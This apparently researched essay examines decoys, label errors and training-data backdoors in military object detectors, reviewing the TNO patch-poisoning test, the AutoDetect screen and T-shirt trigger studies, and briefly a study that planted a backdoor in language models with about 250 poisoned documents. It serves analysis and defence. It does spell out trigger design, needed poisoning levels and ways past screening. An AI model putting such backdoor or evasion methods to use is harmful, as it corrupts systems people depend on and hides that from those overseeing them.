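NATO defended the figure of 93 by saying that it was based on pilots' reports, cockpit video and other intelligence as well as wrecks, and that the Yugoslavs had towed damaged tanks away. If the count of 14 was right and the other 79 strikes all hit decoys, decoys would account for 85% of NATO's revised total. That is an upper limit, and the true share is probably far lower, because some of the 79 were presumably misses, second hits on the same tank, or real tanks that crews later recovered.

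An annotator today should judge vehicles better than the pilots of 1999, who often had only a few seconds and were above 15,000 feet. The annotator has closer pictures, can pause the video and may know what happened afterwards. But an annotator with a quota of frames to label has far less evidence than the people in the Kosovo dispute, who disagreed for months even though they had the cockpit videos and could walk up to the wrecks.

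### One hundred launchers and three hundred decoys

An idealised example shows why these labels matter. A training set contains one picture each of 100 real launchers and 300 decoys that look exactly like them. Annotators label all the real launchers correctly, but they also label a share *m* of the decoys as real and draw no box around the rest.

Because all 400 objects look the same, the detector has to give them all the same confidence score, *s*. Let *n* be the number that carry the label "launcher". A common training method penalises the detector by this amount:

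penalty = −[*n* ln *s* + (400 − *n*) ln(1 − *s*)]

The first part punishes low scores on objects with the label, and the second punishes high scores on objects without it. The penalty is smallest when *n*/*s* = (400 − *n*)/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = *n*/400. The detector therefore learns the share of these objects that annotators called real. Since *n* is 100 + 300*m*, the score is:

*s* = (100 + 300*m*) / 400

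With a threshold of 0.5, the detector either reports all 400 objects or none of them.

| Share of decoys labelled real (*m*) | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Reports nothing and misses all 100 launchers |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Reports nothing and misses all 100 launchers |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | Reaches the threshold |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | Reports 100 launchers and 300 decoys |
| 1 | 1.00 | Reports 100 launchers and 300 decoys |

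If the decoys fool every annotator, three of every four munitions are used on plastic or plywood decoys. At the other end of the table, where annotators make no mistakes, a detector trained on their labels cannot find a single launcher, because most things that look like launchers are decoys.

Still, the careful annotators have the better detector. Its score of 0.25 is accurate for this set, where one in four objects that look like this is real. The operator can lower the threshold to 0.2 and decide whether those odds are worth a shot. If every shot hits, destroying one real launcher would take four drones on average. With Hornet drones at a reported $6,000 each, that would cost $24,000, which is cheap. With missiles at $1 million each, it would cost $4 million, which may be more than the launcher is worth. The careless annotators' detector gives a score of 1.00, so its operator can't tell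 from the score that the odds are one in four.

The example also shows how many decoys an opponent needs. For *R* pictures of real launchers and *D* pictures of decoys, the score is (*R* + *mD*)/(*R* + *D*). With perfect labels, it falls below 0.5 only if decoy pictures outnumber real ones. These are counts of pictures in the training set, not objects in the field. Five dummies that each appear in 60 frames would supply the example's 300 decoy pictures, and 20 well-hidden launchers that each appear in 5 frames would supply its 100 real ones. A dummy in plain view beside a hidden weapon, like the Kozerog, tends to produce this imbalance. Engineers can correct much of it by discarding near-duplicate frames, as they would for any parked vehicle.

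An opponent could exploit this by showing the dummies first and bringing out the real launchers later. After a few months of filming, the other side would have hundreds of correctly labelled dummies and hardly any real launchers, and its retrained detector would dismiss both. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they would all be correct. The opponent would have poisoned the data by controlling only what was filmed. The reports of dummies and mannequins in Ukraine describe attempts to draw immediate fire or attention, and they show no sign of such a plan.

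### When the decoys look different

Few dummies are perfect copies. Suppose wheel tracks lead to 90 of the 100 real launchers but to only 30 of the 300 decoys, because crews carried most decoys into place by hand. The objects still look identical otherwise, and the annotators label all of them correctly.

The detector can now learn two scores. Of the 120 objects with tracks, 90 are real, so their score is 90/120, or 0.75. Of the 280 without tracks, 10 are real, so their score is 10/280, or about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports every object with tracks. It finds 90 of the 100 launchers, and 30 shots are wasted on dummies.

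A detector trained only on the real launchers, with ordinary landscape as the background, would not have needed to learn about the tracks. It would probably have reported all 400 objects, leading to 300 wasted shots. Training on pictures of decoys helps the defender here because it cuts the wasted shots by nine tenths, though the detector then misses ten launchers.

Visible differences also mean that annotators can mislabel more decoys before the detector starts to report them. If annotators label a share *m* of the decoys as real, with the mistakes spread evenly, objects without tracks score (10 + 270*m*)/280. This reaches 0.5 when *m* is about 0.48, compared with a third for decoys that look identical to launchers. If tracks separated launchers from decoys perfectly, the decoys' score would be *m*, and the detector would begin to report them once annotators had mislabelled half.

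In practice, the mistakes would mostly be on the 30 decoys with tracks, because annotators look at the same clues as the detector. If they mislabelled all 30 and no others, every object with tracks would be labelled "launcher" and would score 1.00. The detector would still report the same 120 objects, but it would now score the 30 decoys among them as certain launchers.

How far this helps also depends on the camera. A Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Tracks that are obvious in video from a good reconnaissance drone may not show up in video from the cheap drone that carries the explosive. Annotators can use the better video to decide which objects are decoys and copy those labels to the poorer pictures. But if the poorer pictures show no difference between decoys and real weapons,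 the detector will score 0.25 even with correct labels, as in the first example.

The opponent can also remove the difference in tracks by driving a lorry up to each dummy once. A detector that had learned to rely on tracks would then report the dummies until its owner retrained it. A difference that is harder to fake, such as a real launcher disappearing for two days and coming back, would last longer. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot use such a clue, but an analyst can use it to correct the labels.

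### Maurin's case for deceiving classifiers

Édouard Maurin argues for aiming decoys at machines as well as people, and begins with an experience at the front. On 5 January 2025, in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, Maurin made a radio call pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker there with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. The call had revealed that Russian soldiers held the trench and were listening.

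Maurin concludes that hiding is no longer enough where drones can observe nearly everything, and that an army must also give the enemy false things to see. The deception then targets the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the commander at the end of it. Maurin proposes judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than it cost, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act.

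The drones over Ukraine pass the first test against expensive defences. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs $2,500, so a decoy priced near $10,000 costs more than the interceptor used against it.

Maurin expects a decoy used against a classifier to create a false picture, or at least to take up an analyst's attention and the machine's capacity before one of them rejects it. But Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that reproduce military signatures, and so gains from the belief that decoys work on machines. This commercial interest makes the admission that the effect has not been observed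 more credible, but Maurin's general enthusiasm for decoys somewhat less credible.

The article's evidence is about other kinds of deception. The radio call deceived people, and the decoy drones deceive radar and use up interceptors. Machine vision also makes mistakes. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle and then swerve into a pile of debris. But nobody is known to have put the debris there as a decoy, so the incident is evidence that the weapon is unreliable and doesn't show how well dummies work.

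Maurin expects training to work against the deceiver, and does not propose corrupting the enemy's training data. A new fake may succeed during "a window of first exposure", but a system that has trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. This agrees with the wheel-track example, provided the decoy differs visibly from the real thing and somebody has confirmed what it is. If neither a second drone nor a ground patrol checks, annotators may go on labelling the dummy as a launcher, and the system would then still mistake it for one after each round of retraining.

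## A Dutch test of poisoning on a military vehicle detector

At TNO, Liezenga and colleagues compared a detector trained on tampered pictures with one trained on clean pictures, a comparison neither army in Ukraine has published. TNO has had the statutory task of doing applied research for the Dutch defence ministry since 1947 (TNO, 2022). The researchers assumed an attacker who can secretly edit both the images and the labels before training begins, which is far more access than a truck crew has.

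### 1,456 photographs and a coloured square

The researchers found few public military images with bounding boxes and labels, so they assembled their own set, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. The set is small even compared with public datasets. Singal and Rao (2021) released more than four times as many images in *Military and Civilian Vehicles Classification*, and Avengers Labs has over 3,000 times as many frames.

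The team adapted global misclassification, one of the BadDet backdoor attacks that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. In this attack, one patch anywhere in a picture is meant to make the detector give every object in the picture the same wrong class. To poison a training image, the team put a small colourful square in the top left corner and changed the class name of every object to "military truck", leaving the boxes where they were. In a photograph of two tanks and a car, for example, all three would be labelled "military truck".

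The researchers made the square slightly transparent to imitate the effects of lighting and partial cover, and to make the patch a little harder to notice. Each pixel under the square took 80% of its value from the patch and 20% from the original photograph.

They then trained two detectors from the YOLO family, which finds and names all the objects in a picture in a single pass. YOLOv3 was one of the models Chan and colleagues had attacked, and YOLOv10 is a later version. Both were pretrained, and the team trained them further with 30 passes through MilCivVeh. They tried poisoning rates of 30% and 40% on both models and 20% on YOLOv10 alone, each with nine patch widths from 10 to 50 pixels, for a total of 45 combinations. For each, they measured F1 on clean test images and the attack success rate on test images that all carried the patch.

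An opponent would probably want a different target class, because a tank that the detector calls a military truck is still a military target, whereas one that it calls a civilian car might escape. The study did not test poisoning that makes military vehicles pass as civilian ones. The poisoning it did test could still do harm, since a detector that reports civilian cars as military trucks could lead an army to attack civilians.

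### Why the researchers chose a visible patch

Liezenga and colleagues ruled out attacks that add faint noise while the detector is in use, because these require breaking into well-guarded cameras or networks. A printed patch needs no break-in and is also easier for a camera to capture. In *APRICOT*, a study of printed patches, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) explain that a pattern used outdoors must still work when the angle and light change, so it is usually bolder than a digital alteration.

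A person can easily spot a bold patch in the training set. The TNO researchers accept this, but assume that nobody looks at every image in a large public collection.

These arguments are stronger for the battlefield than for the training set. The attack requires editing the images and labels of at least a fifth of the training set, and the security that protects an army's cameras presumably also protects its own data. The scenario therefore fits an army that trains on someone else's images or has an insider in its labelling chain. A reviewer could also find the poisoning without looking at every image. At a poisoning rate of 30%, a reviewer who opens ten random images has a 97% chance of seeing at least one coloured square. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be about 10%.

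### What the attack achieved

Trained on clean data, YOLOv3 had an F1 score of 94.2% and YOLOv10 had 94.9%. The table gives the attack success rate at each poisoning rate, first as an average over the nine patch widths and then for the most successful width.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Average success | Best success | Patch width at best | F1 at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 21.9% | 28.9% | 15 pixels | 80.1% |
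| YOLOv3 | 40% | 42.6% | 52.2% | 50 pixels | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30 pixels | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 23.1% | 39.4% | 10 pixels | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 42.7% | 49.5% | 35 pixels | 69.1% |

The attack succeeded about half the time at best, and only when the attacker altered 40% of the training set and F1 fell by more than 20 points. Any tester with correctly labelled images would notice that drop. When the attacker altered 20% of the set, the lowest rate tried, the attack almost always failed.

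Chan and colleagues had done much better with the same variant. With YOLOv3, a 30% poisoning rate and a patch 49 pixels wide, they reached 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, a smaller public collection of everyday photographs. The closest TNO setting, a 50-pixel patch at 30%, reached 20.2%. The real gap is probably wider, because Chan and colleagues counted only objects whose class changed because of the trigger, while the TNO figure includes objects the detector would have got wrong anyway.

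The attack was weak partly because it aimed for global misclassification. Chan and colleagues found this variant difficult because the patch sits in a corner, away from the objects it is meant to affect. When they instead tried to make the detector report the patch itself as an object, they succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 10% of images poisoned. Global misclassification was also easier to undo, with its success rate dropping to about 14% after further training on clean images.

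Later work suggests that the small dataset is not the only reason. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested several attacks on detectors in *BadDet+* and concluded that altering the training data alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor. Raising the poisoning rate often failed to help or ruined the detector's ordinary performance. They also found that a high success rate can be misleading. In a BadDet variant that places a patch on the object itself, three detectors trained on COCO reported the attacker's class more than 99% of the time, but they also reported the correct class for the same object in 45% to 76% of attempts. An operator could therefore still see the label "tank" on a tank that the detector had also labelled "truck".

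Dunnett and colleagues also retested the clean-label attack by Cheng and colleagues, which had a reported success rate of more than 92%. When the trigger's size varied with the object's size, as it would in real scenes, the vanishing attack succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time. Some attacks need far fewer poisoned images than TNO's, but their published success rates can depend heavily on how the researchers tested them.

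### Clean images went wrong about as often

The TNO team noticed that their poisoned detectors also called many cars and tanks "military truck" when there was no patch in the picture. The rate was often as high as with the patch, and sometimes higher. Much of the attack's measured success may therefore be ordinary confusion between classes, unrelated to the trigger.

Wrong labels can cause this confusion by themselves. In an idealised version, each tank or car has three similar pictures in the training set, and the detector adopts whichever label most of them carry. If the attacker relabels a share *r* of the pictures at random, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

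3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³

This gives 10% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 22% at 30% and 35% at 40%. The average success rates in the TNO experiment were about 8%, 22% and 43% at the same poisoning rates. The choice of three pictures is arbitrary, so the resemblance proves little about the actual detectors. But it means that a steep rise in the success rate as the poisoning rate increases is not evidence of a working trigger.

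The results for different patch widths also suggest that the labels, rather than the patch, explain the attack's success. If the detectors had learned to respond to the patch, its size would probably have had a consistent effect, but the researchers found no clear trend. Average attack success was also nearly the same for the two detectors at each poisoning rate tested on both, despite their different designs. At every poisoning rate, the patch width that left F1 highest was among the three with the lowest attack success. Confusion would produce this pattern, because a detector that makes fewer mistakes on clean images also makes fewer on patched ones. A successful backdoor would instead combine high F1 with high attack success.

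One result looks more like a backdoor. YOLOv3 at a 40% poisoning rate with the widest patch had the highest success rate of all, 52.2%, and the second-best F1 at that poisoning rate. The trigger may have contributed, but this is one result among 45.

Random labelling errors in earlier experiments did less damage. When Ryoo and colleagues changed a fifth of the class names in COCO, they spread the errors evenly over all the other classes, so no wrong name appeared nearly as often as the right one. In MilCivVeh, every wrong label was "military truck", and there were only three classes. A military detector with a short list of classes may therefore be more vulnerable to deliberate mislabelling than the COCO figures suggest.

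Liezenga and colleagues added the 20% rate to separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of the patches, but at that rate the attack barely worked. A better control would be a third detector trained with the same wrong labels and no patches. If it labelled just as many patched tanks "military truck", the patch would have had no effect. Without this control, the study is good evidence that someone who can relabel a third of a small training set can damage a detector, but weak evidence that they can plant a backdoor in it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the errors seem to have come more from the mislabelled data than from the patch.

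### Screening images with AutoDetect

The same team built a tool called AutoDetect to find patched images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. The researchers trained theirs on COCO, so it became good at rebuilding ordinary scenes. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, should be large around anything unusual, such as a patch.

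A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers only 0.6% of an image of 320 by 320 pixels. Suppose the average error is 0.01 outside the patch and 0.05 inside it. The patch would raise the average over the whole image by only about 2%, too little to notice. AutoDetect therefore slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and averages the error within each position, or slice. The slice that exactly covers the patch would average 0.05, five times the ordinary level.

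To decide how much error is too much, the researchers ran the autoencoder on clean images and fitted a bell curve to the slice errors. For a new image, AutoDetect takes the largest slice error and finds its percentile on that curve. The user sets the cut-off, and the researchers suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

They tested AutoDetect on equal numbers of clean and patched images and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patched image gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. AutoDetect scored 0.965 on COCO, 0.941 on MilCivVeh and 0.970 on VOC2007. Three methods designed to find faults in factory products did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because they rely on normal images looking much the same. PAD, another patch finder, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 on COCO.

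AutoDetect also takes little compute to run and does not need access to the detector. For MilCivVeh, it needed only 99 clean images from the military set to fit the curve, few enough for a person to check by hand.

AutoDetect's flags would be less reliable in a real collection than these scores suggest, because patched images are likely to be rare there. On VOC2007, it classified 95% of the images correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on clean and patched images, then in a collection of 10,000 images with 100 patched ones it would flag 95 patched images and 495 clean ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. In a collection of 5 million frames, the same error rate would produce roughly 250,000 false alarms.

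### What the screen would miss

The first problem is that small patches are hard to detect. A patch 10 pixels wide fills only 16% of a 25-by-25 slice, so with the error values above, the slice average is 0.016 instead of 0.05. On COCO, AUROC fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.802 at 20 pixels and 0.503 at 10 pixels, which is no better than guessing. Shrinking the slice to match the smallest patch raised AUROC only to 0.632. The researchers doubt that such small patches could poison a detector enough to matter. Yet their most successful attack at a 30% poisoning rate used a 10-pixel patch, although wrong labels may explain that result too.

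The patch's appearance also affected how easily it was found. The researchers tried a chessboard and a picture of a banana alongside their usual square. The chessboard was the easiest to find, and the banana, which had a plain white border and less contrast, was the hardest. An opponent could therefore look for a trigger that the autoencoder rebuilds easily, though such a trigger might also be harder for the detector to learn.

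A good plywood decoy of a launcher has the same edges and shadows as a real launcher, so an autoencoder that can rebuild one can rebuild the other. The error is in the label, which AutoDetect does not check. For the same reason, it cannot find a clean photograph of a tank that someone has labelled "civilian car". Liezenga and colleagues expect it to have little success against attacks without patches.

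Even a strange object may escape detection, because autoencoders can rebuild things that were not in their training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a simple example in which every normal data point has two equal coordinates, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). An autoencoder can learn to store one number and write it out twice. It then rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, even though that point is far from the training data. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe a similar failure with images. An autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 can have trouble rebuilding an 8 but rebuild a 1 well, presumably because a 1 shares its strokes with the other digits. A white square on a truck roof could go undetected in the same way, since the COCO photographs contain many pale rectangles.

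False alarms could also cause trouble. Braunegg and colleagues found that their autoencoder wrongly flagged leaves and other fine natural textures, which are common in pictures of vehicles hidden in woods. AutoDetect found the chessboard easily, so it might also flag zebra-striped trucks. If engineers deleted every flagged image, they would remove the pictures the detector needs to learn what a striped truck looks like. A person would therefore have to review the flags. The study did not test whether removing flagged images and retraining produces a better detector.

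### From web photographs to drone footage

MilCivVeh consists mostly of photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicles are fairly large. Liezenga and colleagues say that aerial images would be more useful for many military purposes, and that the field needs larger and more representative datasets to draw firm conclusions.

The size of the vehicles affects whether an opponent could use the attack. If an 8-metre truck is 40 pixels long in a drone image, each metre takes up 5 pixels. A 10-pixel patch would then be 2 metres wide, which fits on a truck. The 25-pixel patch used to test AutoDetect would be 5 metres wide, and the 50-pixel patch from the most successful run would be 10 metres wide, longer than the truck. Global misclassification does not require the patch to touch the target, so an opponent could lay a panel that size on a roof or in a field, but it would be conspicuous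 from the air.

Small objects may also make wrong labels more damaging. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports that a detector of tiny objects lost less than 2 points of average precision from missing and extra labels, even when 60% were affected, but was much more vulnerable to wrong class names and misplaced boxes. The wrong labels, which did most of the harm in the TNO attack, might therefore carry over to drone footage better than the patch would.

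The TNO researchers inserted their patches digitally in both the training and test images, and they say it is unclear whether physical ones would have the same effect. They suggest testing AutoDetect next on APRICOT, a set of photographs that 20 volunteers took of 60 printed patches in public places. Those patches were designed for evasion, to make an unpoisoned detector report an object that was not there. Patches designed for one detector made it report the intended object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs. However, the printed patches usually filled much less of the picture, and they worked in all nine photographs where one filled between 10% and 20% of the frame. Distance may therefore be a bigger obstacle than printing.

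A learned trigger may survive the change better. Dunnett and colleagues trained a newer YOLO model on traffic signs with a blue square added digitally, using the BadDet variant that puts the patch on the object. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on digital test images and 82% on photographs of signs with a real blue square. Those signs were flat and close to the camera, so they were a much easier case than a truck seen from a drone.

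## Clothing and other ordinary objects as triggers

To use a backdoor on a battlefield, an army needs a trigger that a camera can film, such as paint, a tarpaulin or a piece of clothing. Ordinary objects can work as triggers. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made a model misread a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it, and Chen and colleagues fooled a face-recognition system with a pair of sunglasses. Since 2022 several teams have tested clothing as a trigger for detectors, mostly with people standing a few metres from the camera. One team succeeded about nine times in ten after altering 0.14% of the training images, whereas the Dutch team altered 40% and failed about half the time.

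### A blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear

For *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it for about $3.50 and tried to make detectors miss whoever wore it. They filmed three volunteers in this shirt and in black and yellow versions, then drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. They added 502 of these frames, about 3% of the total, to 14,041 everyday photographs from the public VOC collections. During training, the person without a box counted as background, so the detector learned to treat anyone in that shirt as background.

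The researchers tested YOLOv3 on phone videos of people wearing the shirt at distances of up to 10 metres. None of these people had worn it in the training frames. The detector missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, and this figure rose to 98% after the researchers added 50 more poisoned frames taken in poor light and at longer range. On clean photographs, the poisoned detector scored 86.1 out of 100 and an unpoisoned one scored 86.2, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

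The backdoor depended on both the shirt's blue colour and the bear on its front. The detectors still found people wearing the same shirt in red or grey, and they found the wearer of the blue shirt whenever turning round hid the bear.

The attack succeeded in only 14% of frames against Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Faster R-CNN trains on only a random sample of the background regions in each picture, and the sample seldom included the unlabelled person. Ma and colleagues raised the success rate to 94% by also changing the training procedure, which an opponent who only supplies pictures can't do.

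### Poisoned images with correct-looking labels

A reviewer who opened one of those 502 frames would have seen a person without a box. *TransCAB* (2022), from the same group, tried to avoid this visible error by exploiting a difference between the picture a reviewer checks and the data the model receives. Every object the reviewer could see had a correct label. A developer can remove this difference by reviewing images as the model receives them.

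The trigger was again the blue shirt, and only 20 of the 14,041 training photographs were poisoned. When those 20 were picked at random, YOLOv4 missed the wearer more than 80% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on which photographs were picked. One random set gave a miss rate of 94% and another 59%, and the weaker set contained more people with their backs to the camera. Three sets chosen with this in mind gave rates between 90% and 94%.

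The choice of detector mattered just as much. A set of 20 poisoned images worked 95% of the time on YOLOv4 but only 36% of the time on CenterNet, another common detector. Reaching 98% success on CenterNet took about 70 poisoned images, or 0.5%. An opponent who does not know which detector the other side will train would have to plan for the harder case.

### A printed face

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, used a much larger training set, the 118,287 photographs in COCO. Their trigger was a picture of a human face, which they pasted onto people in the photographs and scaled to each person's size. They then changed the labels so that those people counted as background.

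A small YOLOv5 model trained on the poisoned data missed 58% of people with the trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%, 78% at 2% and 85% at 5%. Even a rate of 50% raised this only to 90%. The poisoning rate is the share of labelled objects altered, not images. A COCO photograph usually contains several objects, so 1% still means well over a thousand altered people. Qian and colleagues also assumed that the attacker controls the training and then offers the finished model for download.

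Much of the success came from scaling the trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, the scaled face worked 86% of the time, while faces of a fixed size worked 31% to 50% of the time.

The team then printed the face on a real T-shirt and used a phone to film a person wearing it. A poisoned detector trained to cope with noise and poor light missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of cases, depending on the video, while an unpoisoned detector missed the same person at most 5% of the time. The printed trigger was weaker and much less predictable than pasted triggers.

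### BadDet+ and DETOUR

Two papers from 2026 criticise the earlier attacks as impractical. Dunnett and colleagues object that researchers usually test a trigger in one fixed position, and sometimes at one fixed size, although both vary in real scenes. Their attack, BadDet+, changes the training process itself by adding a penalty whenever the model confidently reports the true class of an object that carries the trigger.

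With half of the training images poisoned, BadDet+ made three detectors miss 97% to 98% of the COCO objects that carried the trigger. It also largely fixed a problem the paper had found in older attacks, where a detector gave an object both the attacker's class and the correct one. With BadDet+, at most about 3% of attacked objects received both. In photographs of real traffic signs with a blue square attached, the attack hid 60% to 85% of the signs, compared with 93% to 98% when the square was added digitally. On one detector, an older method that altered only the training data hid 59% of signs with digital squares but 15% with real ones.

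Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) add in *DETOUR* that cameras struggle to capture faint triggers and that an attacker often can't control where in the picture the trigger will appear. They trained DETR, a detector that relates every part of a picture to every other part, to respond to an ordinary patch in the top left corner of COCO images. The patch changed the class DETR gave objects 85% of the time in that corner, but only 4% on average when they moved it around the picture.

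For their own trigger, Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into the training images at many sizes and positions. The attack worked 85% of the time with the mug in the corner and 83% on average across the whole picture. This required poisoning 30% of the COCO training images, or about 35,000. To make objects disappear, they poisoned 70%, or about 83,000.

Both teams made the trigger more practical, but their attacks require far more access. The attacker trains the model and hands it over, which fits a dishonest supplier rather than a truck crew. Liu and colleagues also measured success by pasting pictures of the mug into COCO photographs, so their results do not show that a real mug in front of a camera would trigger the attack.

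### Why the Dutch test needed so many poisoned images

| Experiment | Intended error | Training images | Poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues | Every object gets one wrong class | Fewer than 1,456 | Up to 437 (30%) | 22–23% on average |
| *TransCAB*, YOLOv4 | Wearer vanishes | 14,041 | 20 (0.14%) | 90–94% |
| Ma and colleagues, YOLOv3 | Wearer vanishes | About 14,500 | 502 (3%) | 86% |
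| Qian and colleagues | Person vanishes | 118,287 | 1% of labelled objects | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Every object gets one wrong class | 118,287 | About 35,000 (30%) | 83–85% |

Trigger placement probably explains most of the gap. The shirt is worn by the person it hides, whereas the Dutch patch sat in a corner, which Chan and colleagues had already found to be less effective. Liezenga and colleagues did not try a patch on the vehicles themselves, which would have tested this explanation.

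Making a detector mislabel the wearer can take more poisoned images than making it miss the wearer, but this depends on the detector. *TransCAB* tested an attack meant to make detectors label the wearer a dining table. On YOLOv4 and CenterNet, this took more poisoned images than hiding the wearer, and on CenterNet it succeeded less than 80% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. But Faster R-CNN made the mistake about 93% of the time after training on only 20 poisoned images.

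Liu and colleagues' result seems to contradict the placement explanation, because their ordinary corner patch had the same goal as the Dutch one and succeeded 85% of the time. The model and dataset may explain the difference, since DETR is built to connect distant parts of a picture and COCO has about 80 times as many images as MilCivVeh. The two teams also seem to have counted differently. By the formula in the *DETOUR* appendix, an image counts as a success if at least one object in it gets the attacker's class. If an image contains five objects and each independently has a 30% chance of getting that class, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An 83% success rate by this count could therefore mean that the attack worked on only 30% of objects.

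The wrong labels themselves seem to have caused most of the errors in the Dutch test, but they do less harm at low poisoning rates. With 3% of the images poisoned, a detector that ignored the shirt would still be trained with a box around nearly every person. The share of poisoned images therefore has a large effect on the detector's ordinary performance, whether or not the trigger works.

Other differences probably matter less. Ma and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data and the Dutch team for 30. The Dutch patch was slightly transparent, but Qian and colleagues found that transparency lowered their results by only about 4 percentage points at poisoning rates of 5% or more. The T-shirt experiments were also easier tests. In *TransCAB*, the poisoned images and the test videos came from the same six kinds of scene, and every test used the same shirt.

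### Share or absolute number

To attack a collection of 5 million frames, like the one at Avengers Labs, an enemy would have to poison about 7,100 frames if success depends on reaching the same share of poisoned images as in *TransCAB*, but only 20 if it depends on reaching the same number.

The detector experiments do not show whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters more. Twenty images worked in one study and several hundred failed in another, but the goals, triggers and detectors all differed. Within a single study, such as the one by Qian and colleagues, the share and the number rise together, so the results can't separate their effects. None of these teams ran a proper test, which would keep the same 20 or 200 poisoned images and add more and more clean ones.

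Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning on language models and reported the results in October 2025. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

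This is only suggestive for detectors. The trigger was a fixed string of characters, and it had the simple effect of making the model produce gibberish. A painted mark looks different in every frame, so a detector probably needs more examples to learn it. The spread from 59% to 94% in *TransCAB* also suggests that 20 good examples can be much more effective than 20 poor ones. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a huge training set is safe just because an enemy could poison only a tiny fraction of it.

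The published percentages are also hard to compare. Dunnett and colleagues point out that some teams count poisoned images, others count poisoned objects, and one uses the chance of adding a fake object to an empty part of the picture. The figure also depends on whether it covers the whole collection or one class. Twenty poisoned frames would be 0.0004% of a collection of 5 million but 2% of a launcher class with 1,000 pictures. If the poisoned share does matter, the share within the class may matter more than the share of the whole collection, which would leave rare weapons the most exposed.

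Poisoned images are harder to find when they make up a smaller share of the training set. If 20 of 14,041 images are poisoned, a reviewer who opens 100 at random has about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of them. If 20 of 5 million are poisoned, the chance is 0.04%.

### From T-shirts to trucks seen from above

These experiments used images of people, street scenes and household objects, whereas the work with a red X on aircraft used overhead imagery. A drone camera would capture each object in far fewer pixels. Dunnett and colleagues made each trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and discarded any trigger smaller than 4 pixels. A truck measuring 40 by 20 pixels would have a trigger 2 pixels wide, which they would have discarded. In a preliminary test by Liu and colleagues, shrinking a patch from 50 pixels to 10 cut its success rate from 87% to less than 10%.

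A truck has room for a much bigger trigger, though. A T-shirt covers much of the wearer's upper body, and a coloured tarpaulin could cover a whole cargo bed. Its colour might still be visible at a distance where a cartoon bear would not. But plain coloured rectangles also appear on market stalls and farm buildings, so one of them could set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

A person can hide a trigger on the front of a shirt by turning away, but a drone directly overhead would see one on a truck's roof whichever way the truck was facing. Most drones film at a slant, though, which squashes the roof in the picture. When Qian and colleagues simulated people turning away from the camera, the attack's success rate fell from 100% face-on to 75% at 30 degrees and 29% at 60 degrees.

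In tests, the trigger worked no worse in rain than in sunshine, and the detector missed the wearer 61% to 78% of the time in three rainy videos. Motion blur weakened the trigger more, cutting its success rate from 81% to 34% and then to 15% as the blur increased. That matters for a fast drone with a cheap camera. Snow or mud could cover a roof marking completely.

The need for wrong labels is a bigger obstacle than any of these. In the T-shirt experiments, the training data had no box around the person in blue. An enemy annotator who sees a truck with a painted roof will label it "truck", which teaches the detector to find marked trucks when the crew wants it to miss them. The crew would need annotators to overlook the vehicle while the camera records the mark clearly, but annotators are also likely to notice a mark bold enough for the detector to learn.

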